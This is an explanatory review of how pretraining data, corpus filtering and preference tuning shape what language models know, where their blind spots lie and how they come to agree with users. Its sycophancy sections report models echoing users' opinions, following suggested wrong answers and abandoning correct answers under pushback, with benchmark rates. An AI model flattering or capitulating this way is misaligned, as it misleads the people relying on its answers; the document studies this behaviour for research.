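# How pretraining data and preference tuning shape what language models know, what they miss and how readily they agree

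## How language models are trained and what is being measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them in stages. The first, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the text predictor into an assistant using much smaller sets of example conversations and judgements about which of two answers is better.

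The finished assistant knows a great deal, has gaps that are hard to predict, and often agrees too readily with its user. Researchers disagree about which training stage causes which of these traits. They dispute whether a model that fails to state a fact never learned it, or learned it but can't recall it when asked. They also dispute whether preference tuning makes a model agreeable or whether it was agreeable already. The answers depend on what data each stage uses and what the tests measure.

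### The stages

In pretraining the model works through documents one token at a time and gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Training adjusts the network's weights to make this sum small:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The formula has no term for truth, so a sentence repeated on thousands of pages becomes probable whether it is a fact or a popular mistake. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer wants the model to be aware of the misconception but not to assert it half the time.

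Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has one of the best-documented training recipes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The web pages run up to the end of 2024, and a filter keeps only those in English. Building the base model takes more than 90% of all the computing.

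Mid-training comes next, with the same objective and a smaller, selected mix. For Olmo 3 this is 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining amount. Good web pages make up a fifth of it, and the rest is largely maths, code and question-and-answer text that other models wrote. About 6 billion tokens are instruction data, meaning requests paired with answers. Researchers call the model at this point the base model and treat it as not yet taught to be an assistant, but Olmo 3's base model has already been trained on millions of assistant-style examples. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports a similar practice for a small model, with instruction data added in the last tenth of pretraining and about 140 billion tokens of written-out reasoning after that. This complicates much of the later evidence, because if such a base model defers to users, it may have learned to do so from the instruction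 data rather than from the web at large.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with answers. The dataset for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary chat, has 2.15 million prompts, about 300,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Other models wrote many of the answers. The Olmo team, for instance, replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. The objective is still next-token prediction, but usually only the assistant's tokens count toward the loss. Hugging Face, for example, masked out the user's turns. SFT trains the model to imitate every answer and has no way to mark one as bad.

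Preference tuning supplies those means. In its original form the SFT model writes two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks one. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, then turns the picks into a reward. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

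When two answers have equal rewards, the chance that a labeller prefers either one is 50%. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the chance that the labeller prefers it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every answer's reward changes nothing. The rewards are chosen to best explain the labellers' choices. If labellers lean towards flattering answers, flattery raises an answer's reward just as accuracy does.

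Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to these comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate model. Its central idea is that the language model already contains a reward, given by how much more probable an answer has become since tuning began:

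$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the old model, normally the SFT checkpoint, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the weights until the formula predicts the recorded preferences. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the preferred answer is now twice as probable as under the old model and the rejected one half as probable, the reward gap is about 0.14. The formula then gives the recorded preference a probability of only 53%, so training continues to widen the gap. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest adjustments for pairs in which the rejected answer still has the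 higher implicit reward.

Recent open models mostly do without human labellers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs by source. In 125,000 pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the very small Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, and nobody compared the two. In another 125,000, the answers came from a pool of 23 open models and GPT-4.1 judged them. The last 10,000 are longer conversations. The tuned model learns the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint to imitate only the preferred answers, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO on both preferred and rejected answers instead raised the average to 72.9.

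The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and a correct answer earns a fixed reward. This works for maths problems and for instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Olmo 3's version of the stage also includes general chat, where another language model scores the answer. The kinds of answer that model scores highly therefore also influence Olmo 3's final checkpoint.

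### One question through the stages

Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a strong base model, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation correctly begins with George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and soon moves on to a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. The model has learned the fact but has not yet been trained to give the name and stop.

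After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a million or so examples of questions with answers, the model's likely reply is one sentence naming Bush. Lambert describes SFT as largely teaching format and the basics of following instructions. But it can do more harm or good than that description suggests, because the examples also affect how confident the model's answers sound and whether "I don't know" is ever a normal reply.

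A rater might compare two correct answers, one that gives only Bush's name and one that adds the dates of his two terms. Because both are correct, the rater can choose only on length and manner, which fits Lambert's description of preference tuning as mostly a matter of style. But if the user had written that they were fairly sure it was Bill Clinton, one answer might correct the user while the other politely agreed. A rater who remembers the date will pick the correction, but one who doesn't, or who likes the warmer answer, may pick the agreement. Bradley-Terry converts either choice into reward in the same way. In the Qwen3 pairs, a rule replaces the rater and always prefers the large model's answer, whether it corrects the user or agrees.

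RLVR could in principle check the reply for the word "Bush", but a question like this would rarely come up in training sets made up mainly of maths, code and precise instructions.

### What the tests count

A test of knowledge measures the share of factual questions that a model answers correctly without looking anything up. On a sample of SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, Ettinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Instruct 7B got 3.3% right from its weights alone and 79.2% with web search.

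Scores also depend on the form of the question. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scored 49% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, when it had to write the answer, and 78% on a multiple-choice version. Lucky guesses account for some of the difference. The rest suggests that the model can recognise some facts it fails to produce, so a wrong answer does not by itself show that a fact is absent. The dispute over encoding and recall starts from this problem. Scores also change between training stages that are not meant to teach facts. On PopQA, which asks short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 16.5% after SFT, 20.7% after DPO and 14.1% at the end of training. It seems unlikely that the model learned and then lost that many facts in so little training, so part of the change probably comes from how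 it answers.

A language model has a blind spot when it does markedly worse on one language, subject or period than on comparable questions about another, or when it leaves out a viewpoint that a known share of people hold. A blind spot is a pattern over many questions, so one wrong answer is not enough to establish it. Researchers need to compare the model's results on matched sets of questions. Questions about viewpoints have no correct answer, so for those they also need a survey of what people think.

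Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The term covers four behaviours, each with its own kind of test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran published benchmarks for three of these behaviours.

The first is echoing an opinion. The user gives a short biography that includes a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. It does not measure accuracy, because often neither position is simply wrong. A model that ignored the biography would also match some users by chance.

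Following a suggested answer is closer to an error of fact. The user suggests an answer before the model has given one, as in the Clinton example, and researchers measure how far accuracy drops compared with the same question asked neutrally. This is deference, and because the suggestion is in the prompt, researchers can test for it in a base model that has not been tuned for conversation.

Testing for capitulation takes two turns, because a model capitulates when it answers correctly and then drops its answer after the user objects. Yang and colleagues used 500 maths and 500 medical questions, with objections that escalate from a plain denial to claims of authority, then an argument, then a citation. Blank and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study had first answered correctly, and averaged the results over 11 different objections. Both teams tested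 Olmo 3 7B after SFT, and its capitulation rate was 60.5% in Yang and colleagues' test and 12% in Blank and colleagues' test. Such rates can be compared across checkpoints within one test, but hardly at all between tests. Blank and colleagues' test is better for comparing checkpoints because each one faces objections on the same questions. In Yang and colleagues' test, a checkpoint can only drop the answers it got right, and that set changes from one training stage to the next.

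There is no answer key for judging whether a model should validate a user's conduct. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark called ELEPHANT, which includes 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum members had decided that all 2,000 posters did. A judge model, GPT-4o, marks whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The same judge scores human replies to provide a baseline. Because sympathy is often appropriate, a model's rate suggests a fault only when compared with the human rate.

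Some evidence suggests that these behaviours are also separate inside the models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise lie along distinct directions in a model's internal activations, and that researchers could strengthen or weaken each without disturbing the others. The experiments covered only those three behaviours. Still, a training stage that increases capitulation does not necessarily increase flattery, and two teams who reach opposite conclusions about "sycophancy" may both be right about what they measured. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a different classification, based on what the model aligns itself with, how the reply accommodates the user and how serious the consequences are. That classification suits judging single replies, but the evidence on training stages comes from benchmarks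 and uses their categories.

### Why open models carry most of the evidence

Someone who has only a finished assistant can measure its habits but cannot tell which training stage produced them. This is the case for most well-known models. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that developers had not released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Many companies publish weights for download, but usually without the data or the checkpoints saved during training.

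A few groups release everything. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints, one for every thousand training steps, and with tools for looking up which text the model saw at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) extended this to thousands of checkpoints, and Olmo 3 covers every stage from the web crawl to the final chat model. Three model families now supply most of the comparisons between stages:

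| | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Tülu 3 8B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | Meta's Llama 3.1, corpus not public | 11.2 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, then 50 billion of long documents | none of its own | 100 billion tokens for long texts, about 140 billion of reasoning |
| SFT | 2.15 million prompts | 939,344 prompts | 1.8 billion tokens |
| Preference tuning | 259,922 prompts, DPO | 354,192 pairs, DPO | Tülu 3's pairs plus new Qwen3 pairs, a variant of DPO |
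| Final reinforcement learning | maths, code and general chat | maths and precise instructions | none |

With such releases, researchers can run the same test on the checkpoints before and after a training stage, and search that stage's data for whatever might explain a change. They can also repeat the stage with different data. This gives the strongest evidence of the three, because a difference between two checkpoints may come from the data, the objective or simply more training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) starts from a published OLMo 2 checkpoint, including the optimizer's internal state, and reruns mid-training, SFT, DPO and RLVR, with a treated model and a control that share the same post-training settings.

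Some comparisons between open checkpoints are still imprecise. A base model has no chat format, so Yang and colleagues gave base checkpoints a plain question-and-answer prompt on the advice benchmark and discarded incoherent replies. Any difference between the base model and the SFT model therefore reflects the change in prompt as well as the training. Also, because Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, nobody outside Meta can search the pretraining corpus for the source of a behavior the base model already has.

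The larger uncertainty is about the models that most people use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the preference data for their leading models or the checkpoints between training stages. Those models are probably far larger than the 3 to 8 billion parameters in the table, and size may matter, since Blank and colleagues found that larger and more capable models often capitulate more. The source of the preferences may matter even more, because the open preference pairs come almost entirely from AI models. If a company tunes its assistant on the choices of paid raters or the approval of its users, researchers cannot use the open checkpoints to measure how much sycophancy that adds.

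## The case that the training corpus decides what a model knows

On one view, a model knows little beyond the facts that appear often enough in its pretraining corpus. Nearly all of a model's exposure to any given fact comes from pretraining, because the later stages use far less text and mostly teach behaviour. If this view is right, researchers can predict many of a model's gaps by counting documents, and would need to add text about the subject or build a larger model to close them.

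### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first large tests of this view in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used a program to identify the people, places and things named in each document across 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text. For each question in two standard quiz sets, they then counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. If the question is where Dante was born, a document counts when it mentions both Dante and Florence.

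Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (network weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% with around 10,000. These counts are rough, because when the team read a sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained part of the answer.

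Human annotators who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so questions about rare facts are not more confusing in themselves. Famous and obscure subjects might still differ in other ways, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had had few, because the original model already did badly on them.

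The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. The team looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted. Comparing these with questions whose documents remained would have separated the effect of the missing documents from the general decline. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

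In the same work, the accuracy of the BLOOM models on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size. If that trend continued, a model would need $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model. Collecting text from other sources would not help much either, because facts that were rare in one corpus were rare in all five that the team compared.

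That forecast extends a line from one family of models across nearly seven orders of magnitude, so the figure deserves little weight. The slow rise in accuracy with model size has held up better. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions in seven grades of obscurity, and accuracy again rose with the logarithm of size. Newer models did not do significantly better on these questions than older ones of the same size, although small new models now match much larger old ones on reasoning tests. A model can't work out the year a student hacking contest began from anything else it knows, so it has to store the year. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Part of the neat trend with size arises because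 Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

### How a fact builds up and fades

Studying finished models shows that frequency matters but not how. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked individual facts as a model learned them. They resumed pretraining from checkpoints of the first OLMo models, using the original data but inserting short passages every 100 steps about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. A step is one update of the weights and here covered about 4 million tokens. They repeated some passages ten times word for word, presented some in ten different wordings, and showed others only once. After every step, they measured the log-probability the model gave to the correct ending of a sentence about the invented fact.

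Each encounter raised the log-probability within a few dozen steps. It then sank again while the model trained on other text, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each tenfold increase in the time since the last encounter cost about the same share of the gain, which gives this approximate rule:

$$R(T)\approx a\,\log_{10}\frac{T_0}{T}$$

$R$ is the share of the gain that remains after $T$ more tokens, $a$ is the rate of decay, and $T_0$ is the number of tokens after which none of the gain remains. For the 7-billion-parameter model, at a checkpoint after 500 billion tokens of training, the measured values are 0.23 for $a$ and about 87 billion tokens for $T_0$. These values are for reworded passages and a reworded test sentence. After 100 steps, or about 420 million tokens, the model has lost nearly half of the gain.

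Chang and colleagues infer a *learnability threshold* from this. If the gap between two encounters with a fact is longer than $T_0$, the model loses all it gained from the first before the second occurs, and it will never learn the fact however long it trains.

Take two facts whose answers both start with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose that every encounter adds 1 to the log-probability, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7, and that each gain then fades separately according to the rule. (The size of the gain is invented for the example, and separate fading is a simplification.)

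The first fact appears in the training data once every billion tokens. By the second encounter, 0.45 of the first gain is left. By the third, the remains of the first two gains add up to 0.82. The total keeps rising until the oldest gains have faded completely, then levels off at about 8.4. The probability of the right answer is then about 43%, so the model will often produce it.

The second fact appears once every 100 billion tokens. By each new appearance, the gain from the previous one is gone and the probability is back at 1 in 10,000. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the fact would appear 59 times, and the probability would still be 1 in 10,000 just before the last appearance.

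The threshold is uncertain. The team trained for only about 1,500 more steps, or 6 billion tokens, after the last insertions, so the figure of 87 billion comes from extending a fitted line about 14 times further than the data. The figure also depends on training settings. At a later checkpoint, where each update was smaller, the same calculation gives about 295 billion tokens. With batches a sixteenth of the size, it gives about 2.5 billion. The team also measured only probabilities and did not check when the model would begin to state a fact in its own output.

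Another of their findings strengthens the case that what a model knows depends on how often it encounters each fact. Later checkpoints gained no more from an encounter than earlier ones did. A model apparently doesn't get better at picking up facts as it trains, so longer training would help mainly by exposing it to more facts, more often.

Invented passages shown on a fixed schedule differ greatly from ordinary text, where facts appear irregularly and in many forms. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) studied real facts instead in *LMEnt*. They labelled mentions of more than 7 million people, places and things in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They then trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on this text, and could look up every training step at which a model saw both the subject and the answer of a question.

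The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy on PopQA better than views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the usual proxy for frequency. The models scored 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appear together and 7.4% overall. The first OLMo 1B, trained on far more text, also scored 66% on those questions and 10.4% overall.

Gottesman and colleagues also compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart to see which facts the largest model had gained and lost. As expected, it learned common facts more readily than rare ones. But it forgot 5.2% of the facts that it had seen more than 1,000 times between two checkpoints, and it learned 8% of those it had seen ten times or fewer. Neither result fits a simple frequency threshold for learning. Some of the rare successes may be lucky guesses, because a question about someone's country or religion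 has only a few likely answers. Others may be facts that the model had just seen and would soon lose. It is harder to explain why the model forgot very common facts.

Later experiments suggest that obscure facts are also hard to add after the main training. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for 100 passes over documents about chosen entities. The model became steadily better at predicting the text, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. The best predictor of whether a model learned an updated fact was how common the entity was. Gains on rare entities were small and brief, and no model ever learned the facts about some of them. The experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, so full training might do better.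 Even so, a fine-tuning set that mentions an obscure person once or twice is unlikely to achieve more than 100 passes over documents about that person.

### How much a model can hold

A model also needs enough capacity to store what it learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated this capacity by training models on invented biographies whose information content they could calculate. Each person has a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Specifying one city out of 200 takes $\log_2 200$, or 7.6 bits, and the five attributes together take about 47 bits.

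When a model had seen every fact 1,000 times, it stored about 2 bits per parameter, and this held across model sizes and several designs. At 100 exposures the figure fell to about 1 bit. For a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters the calculation is

$$7\times10^{9}\ \text{parameters}\times 2\ \text{bits}=14\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}=1.75\ \text{gigabytes}$$

This is enough for about 300 million of the invented biographies, leaving aside the names. Allen-Zhu and Li believe it is also more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which they put at 20.5 billion words. That comparison relies on a guess that a word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average. If the guess is roughly right, a 7-billion-parameter model has room for far more than it can state, so a lack of space is probably not the main reason Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scores low on PopQA.

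The estimate of 2 bits assumes that the facts are random and independent, so the model can't save space by spotting patterns. It also assumes that every fact is equally common and that the corpus contains nothing else. Real corpora are very different. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of useless text for every useful one and kept the useful facts at 100 exposures, the amount stored fell by a factor of 20. A similar loss would reduce the storage of a 7-billion-parameter model from 7 billion bits to 350 million, or about 44 megabytes. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, as a web address might mark text from Wikipedia, cut the loss to a factor of two.

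Other text does so much damage because it competes for the model's limited capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web pages. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a mix that was 20% biographies, learned almost none of them even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to climb only when biographies made up more than 30% of the mix. Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. Training lowers the total prediction error, so a model does best to use its limited capacity where it removes the most error. That capacity goes to common patterns in web text until a biography appears often enough that learning it reduces the error more.

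In one of their experiments, discarding data helped. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. When the team kept just over half of the biographies without changing their total share of the training mix, each one appeared more often and accuracy rose to almost 40%. The number of encounters a model needs to learn a fact therefore depends on what else is in the corpus, and a fact that is frequent enough in one mix may be too rare in another.

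Researchers also disagree about whether capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained tiny one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts and showed them each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a model could memorise perfectly grew exponentially with its width, the length of the vectors it computes with. They believe earlier studies found linear growth because those studies trained their models too little and tuned the settings too loosely.

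The parameter count leaves out the table of entity vectors, which grows with the set of facts. Rare facts also don't appear 40,000 times in a real corpus. But if the result carries over to large models, it supports the view that the corpus decides what a model knows, because limited capacity would then explain even fewer of the gaps in a model's knowledge.

### What frequency leaves out

Writers mention famous people often, but they also describe them in many different ways and often give their full names. Both the variety and the full names seem to help a model learn. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among common facts, the ones a model got right had a slightly larger share of passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it in several sentence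 patterns during pretraining. When accuracy rises with the number of documents that mention a fact, part of the rise may therefore come from more varied wording.

The counts can also be too high, because many documents mention two names without stating the fact that links them. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training data of 360-million-parameter models, which gave an exact count of exposures. Accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Studies that count mentions of entities report much slower learning, possibly because of this overcounting.

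Model size also matters, which a strict version of the view leaves out. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, searched models for a simple rule that leads from a subject to its answer, such as from Miles Davis to the trumpet. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, such a rule reliably appeared once a relation's subjects and answers had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in the training data. In the 1-billion-parameter version, it took about 4,000 occurrences. It made no difference whether they came early or late in training.

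Gu and colleagues found a similar effect when they measured the share of the corpus that a fact must make up for a model to learn it. A tenfold increase in model size lowered that share about 14-fold. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could also answer PopQA questions about less popular facts. But when Gottesman and colleagues compared models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and hardly better on rarer ones. Size may help with rare facts only in models larger than these.

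Repetition can also make up for a model's smaller size. In *Octen-WebGR* (2026), models learned to match search queries to web addresses. A model with 0.6 billion parameters that saw each pair 16 times put the right address first for 67.4% of the queries, while a model with 14 billion parameters that saw each pair twice did so for 64.3%. But seeing the same queries again did not help the small model with new queries about the same pages, and it needed to train on different queries to improve on those.

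These results support a weaker version of the view. The corpus largely determines the order in which models learn facts, with common ones first, and a model's size affects how many of the rarer ones it learns.

Someone who uses a model with a search tool depends much less on this order. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose most on rare facts, and the models, like people, did better on rare facts than on common ones. A keyword search that returned three paragraphs also helped at every level of frequency, although it found the right text somewhat less often for rare facts. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B's jump on SimpleQA with web search suggests how large the benefit can be. Search doesn't change the weights, so the corpus may still determine what the model itself knows.

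The document counts have a more serious limitation as evidence about the weights, because they are compared only with how often a model answers correctly. Common facts may be easier to recall as well as easier to learn, and either could make accuracy rise with frequency.

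## How selecting and filtering the corpus creates blind spots

If a model learns what its corpus repeats, the people who prepare the corpus help to decide what the model knows. Most web pages never reach the model. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and trained on about 3 billion:

| Step in preparing Olmo 3's web pages | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages collected from the web, 2013 to 2024 | 252.6 billion |
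| Rules on web address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.7 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of passages repeated across pages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

The biggest cuts probably did the model little harm. The length rule, which drops very short and very long documents, removed 40% of the pool, and three-quarters of the documents that passed the rules were exact or near copies. Blind spots are more likely to come from smaller cuts that remove a larger share of the text from some sites, languages and writers than from others.

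### Sites that never enter the corpus

Olmo 3's web pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive that most developers of language models use. Its crawler misses many sites. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry in October 2026. Of these, 7,787 responded, but only 2,254 were among the domains that Common Crawl had recorded that summer. Common Crawl's lists covered 24% of registered domains in Slovakia and 13% in Germany. Many of the missing domains may hold little text, so the share of text lost is probably smaller than the share of domains missed.

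Site owners can also turn crawlers away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 9.5% of the million most visited sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among news outlets, 55% of those that a media-rating site scored high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those it scored low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) similarly reports that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

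Blocking may already affect training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus made from Common Crawl, and found that the share of text from highly factual outlets had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%. Blocking is one of several possible causes. The share of FineWeb text that scored well for educational quality rose slightly over the years, so there was no general decline in quality.

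Some website owners may never have thought about AI training. Lawenda traced 78% of Czech opt-outs to settings that a software platform or hosting company applies by default. Whether a small shop's pages end up in a corpus can therefore depend on the company that runs its site.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters to measure what a model loses when developers honour opt-outs. One model was trained on all of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb with the highest educational scores. The other was trained on the same corpus without the sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which left 8% fewer tokens. Their averages on ten general tests were almost the same, at 42.5 and 42.8. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average still hardly changed.

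Copying probably explains much of this. Other sites had republished long passages from the *New York Times*, so these passages still matched 0.27% of documents in the reduced corpus, compared with 0.35% in the full one. Specialised knowledge is harder to replace. The model trained without the blocked sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and leaving out major medical publishers caused a noticeable loss of medical knowledge. English may also lose more than other languages. *Apertus* (2025) reports that applying current opt-outs to older crawls removed more English tokens than tokens in other languages.

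### Rules about language and wording

Olmo 3's English filter uses a small classifier to predict the language of each page. It removed only 2.4% of the original pool, but that figure understates its effect because the filter ran after other rules had discarded most pages. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), the language filter ran early and removed about half of all documents.

Text in languages other than English can be scarce even for developers who want it. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a model built mainly for German. From one Common Crawl release of 2.3 billion documents, the team kept 19.2 million as German, and only 1.87 million of those passed the remaining filters. Classifiers also often fail to recognise smaller languages and dialects. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, language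 and quality filters together effectively remove minority dialects and languages with little written text online.

Blocklists cause a similar loss within English. The makers of C4, a widely used corpus from 2019, deleted pages that contained any word from a list of obscene terms. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. They found that the blocklist removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar.

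The labels are rough, since native speakers who checked samples found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The speakers also judged that more than a quarter of the genuine examples in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to reproduce. Dropping the blocklist would bring back more of the dialect, but some of the restored text would be caricature.

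Filters against harmful content differ in which groups they affect most. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on Common Crawl samples and counted how many mentions of known people each one removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. They conclude that filtering affects women most, but the two quality filters they tested affected men more. The stricter one removed 33% of mentions of Western women and 45% of mentions of Western men.

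Both differences are small compared with the imbalance in the unfiltered samples, which mentioned Western men about 16 times as often as women from formerly colonised countries and minorities. A filter that removed mentions of both groups at the same rate would have left that ratio unchanged.

### Quality scores and the final mix

Olmo 3's quality classifier learned from good examples taken from chatbot conversations, instruction data and a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and from bad examples taken from ordinary web pages. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a clear answer to a question. Accurate parish records or fishing forum posts could still score badly.

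Such scores may measure something narrower than quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that these classifiers help mainly by discarding poor text, and that the pages they keep do not especially resemble the good examples. One classifier had learned to favour short texts.

The scores also affect how often a fact appears in the training data. Removing copies lowers the count for a fact that many sites pasted word for word, but not for one that many people described in their own words. Ettinger and colleagues then add some repetition back by including the best-scoring pages several times. In one of their examples, they drop the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times each.

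The team chose the proportion of each topic by training many tiny models on different mixes and using their results to predict which mix would do best on a set of test tasks. The chosen mix contained far more science, technology and software than the web does. It also repeated the separate collection of maths pages more than four times and left out about a third of the Wikipedia text. When the team used only maths, coding or question-answering tasks, the mix shifted to suit them. A subject that none of the tasks measures has little influence on the mix, and its share may shrink to make room for others.

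Filtering generally improves models. In a trial with 1-billion-parameter models, the new mix improved the average result, and scores fell slightly on only 13 of 54 tasks. Hugging Face reported that models trained on FineWeb-Edu beat those trained on every other open web corpus on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. Filtering out abuse doesn't have to remove much data either. The toxicity classifier described in *Dolma* (2024), the account of the corpus behind the first OLMo models, marked about 1% of the data for removal. Allen-Zhu and Li found that useless text greatly reduces how many facts a model can store, so a model trained on the raw web would probably know less overall.

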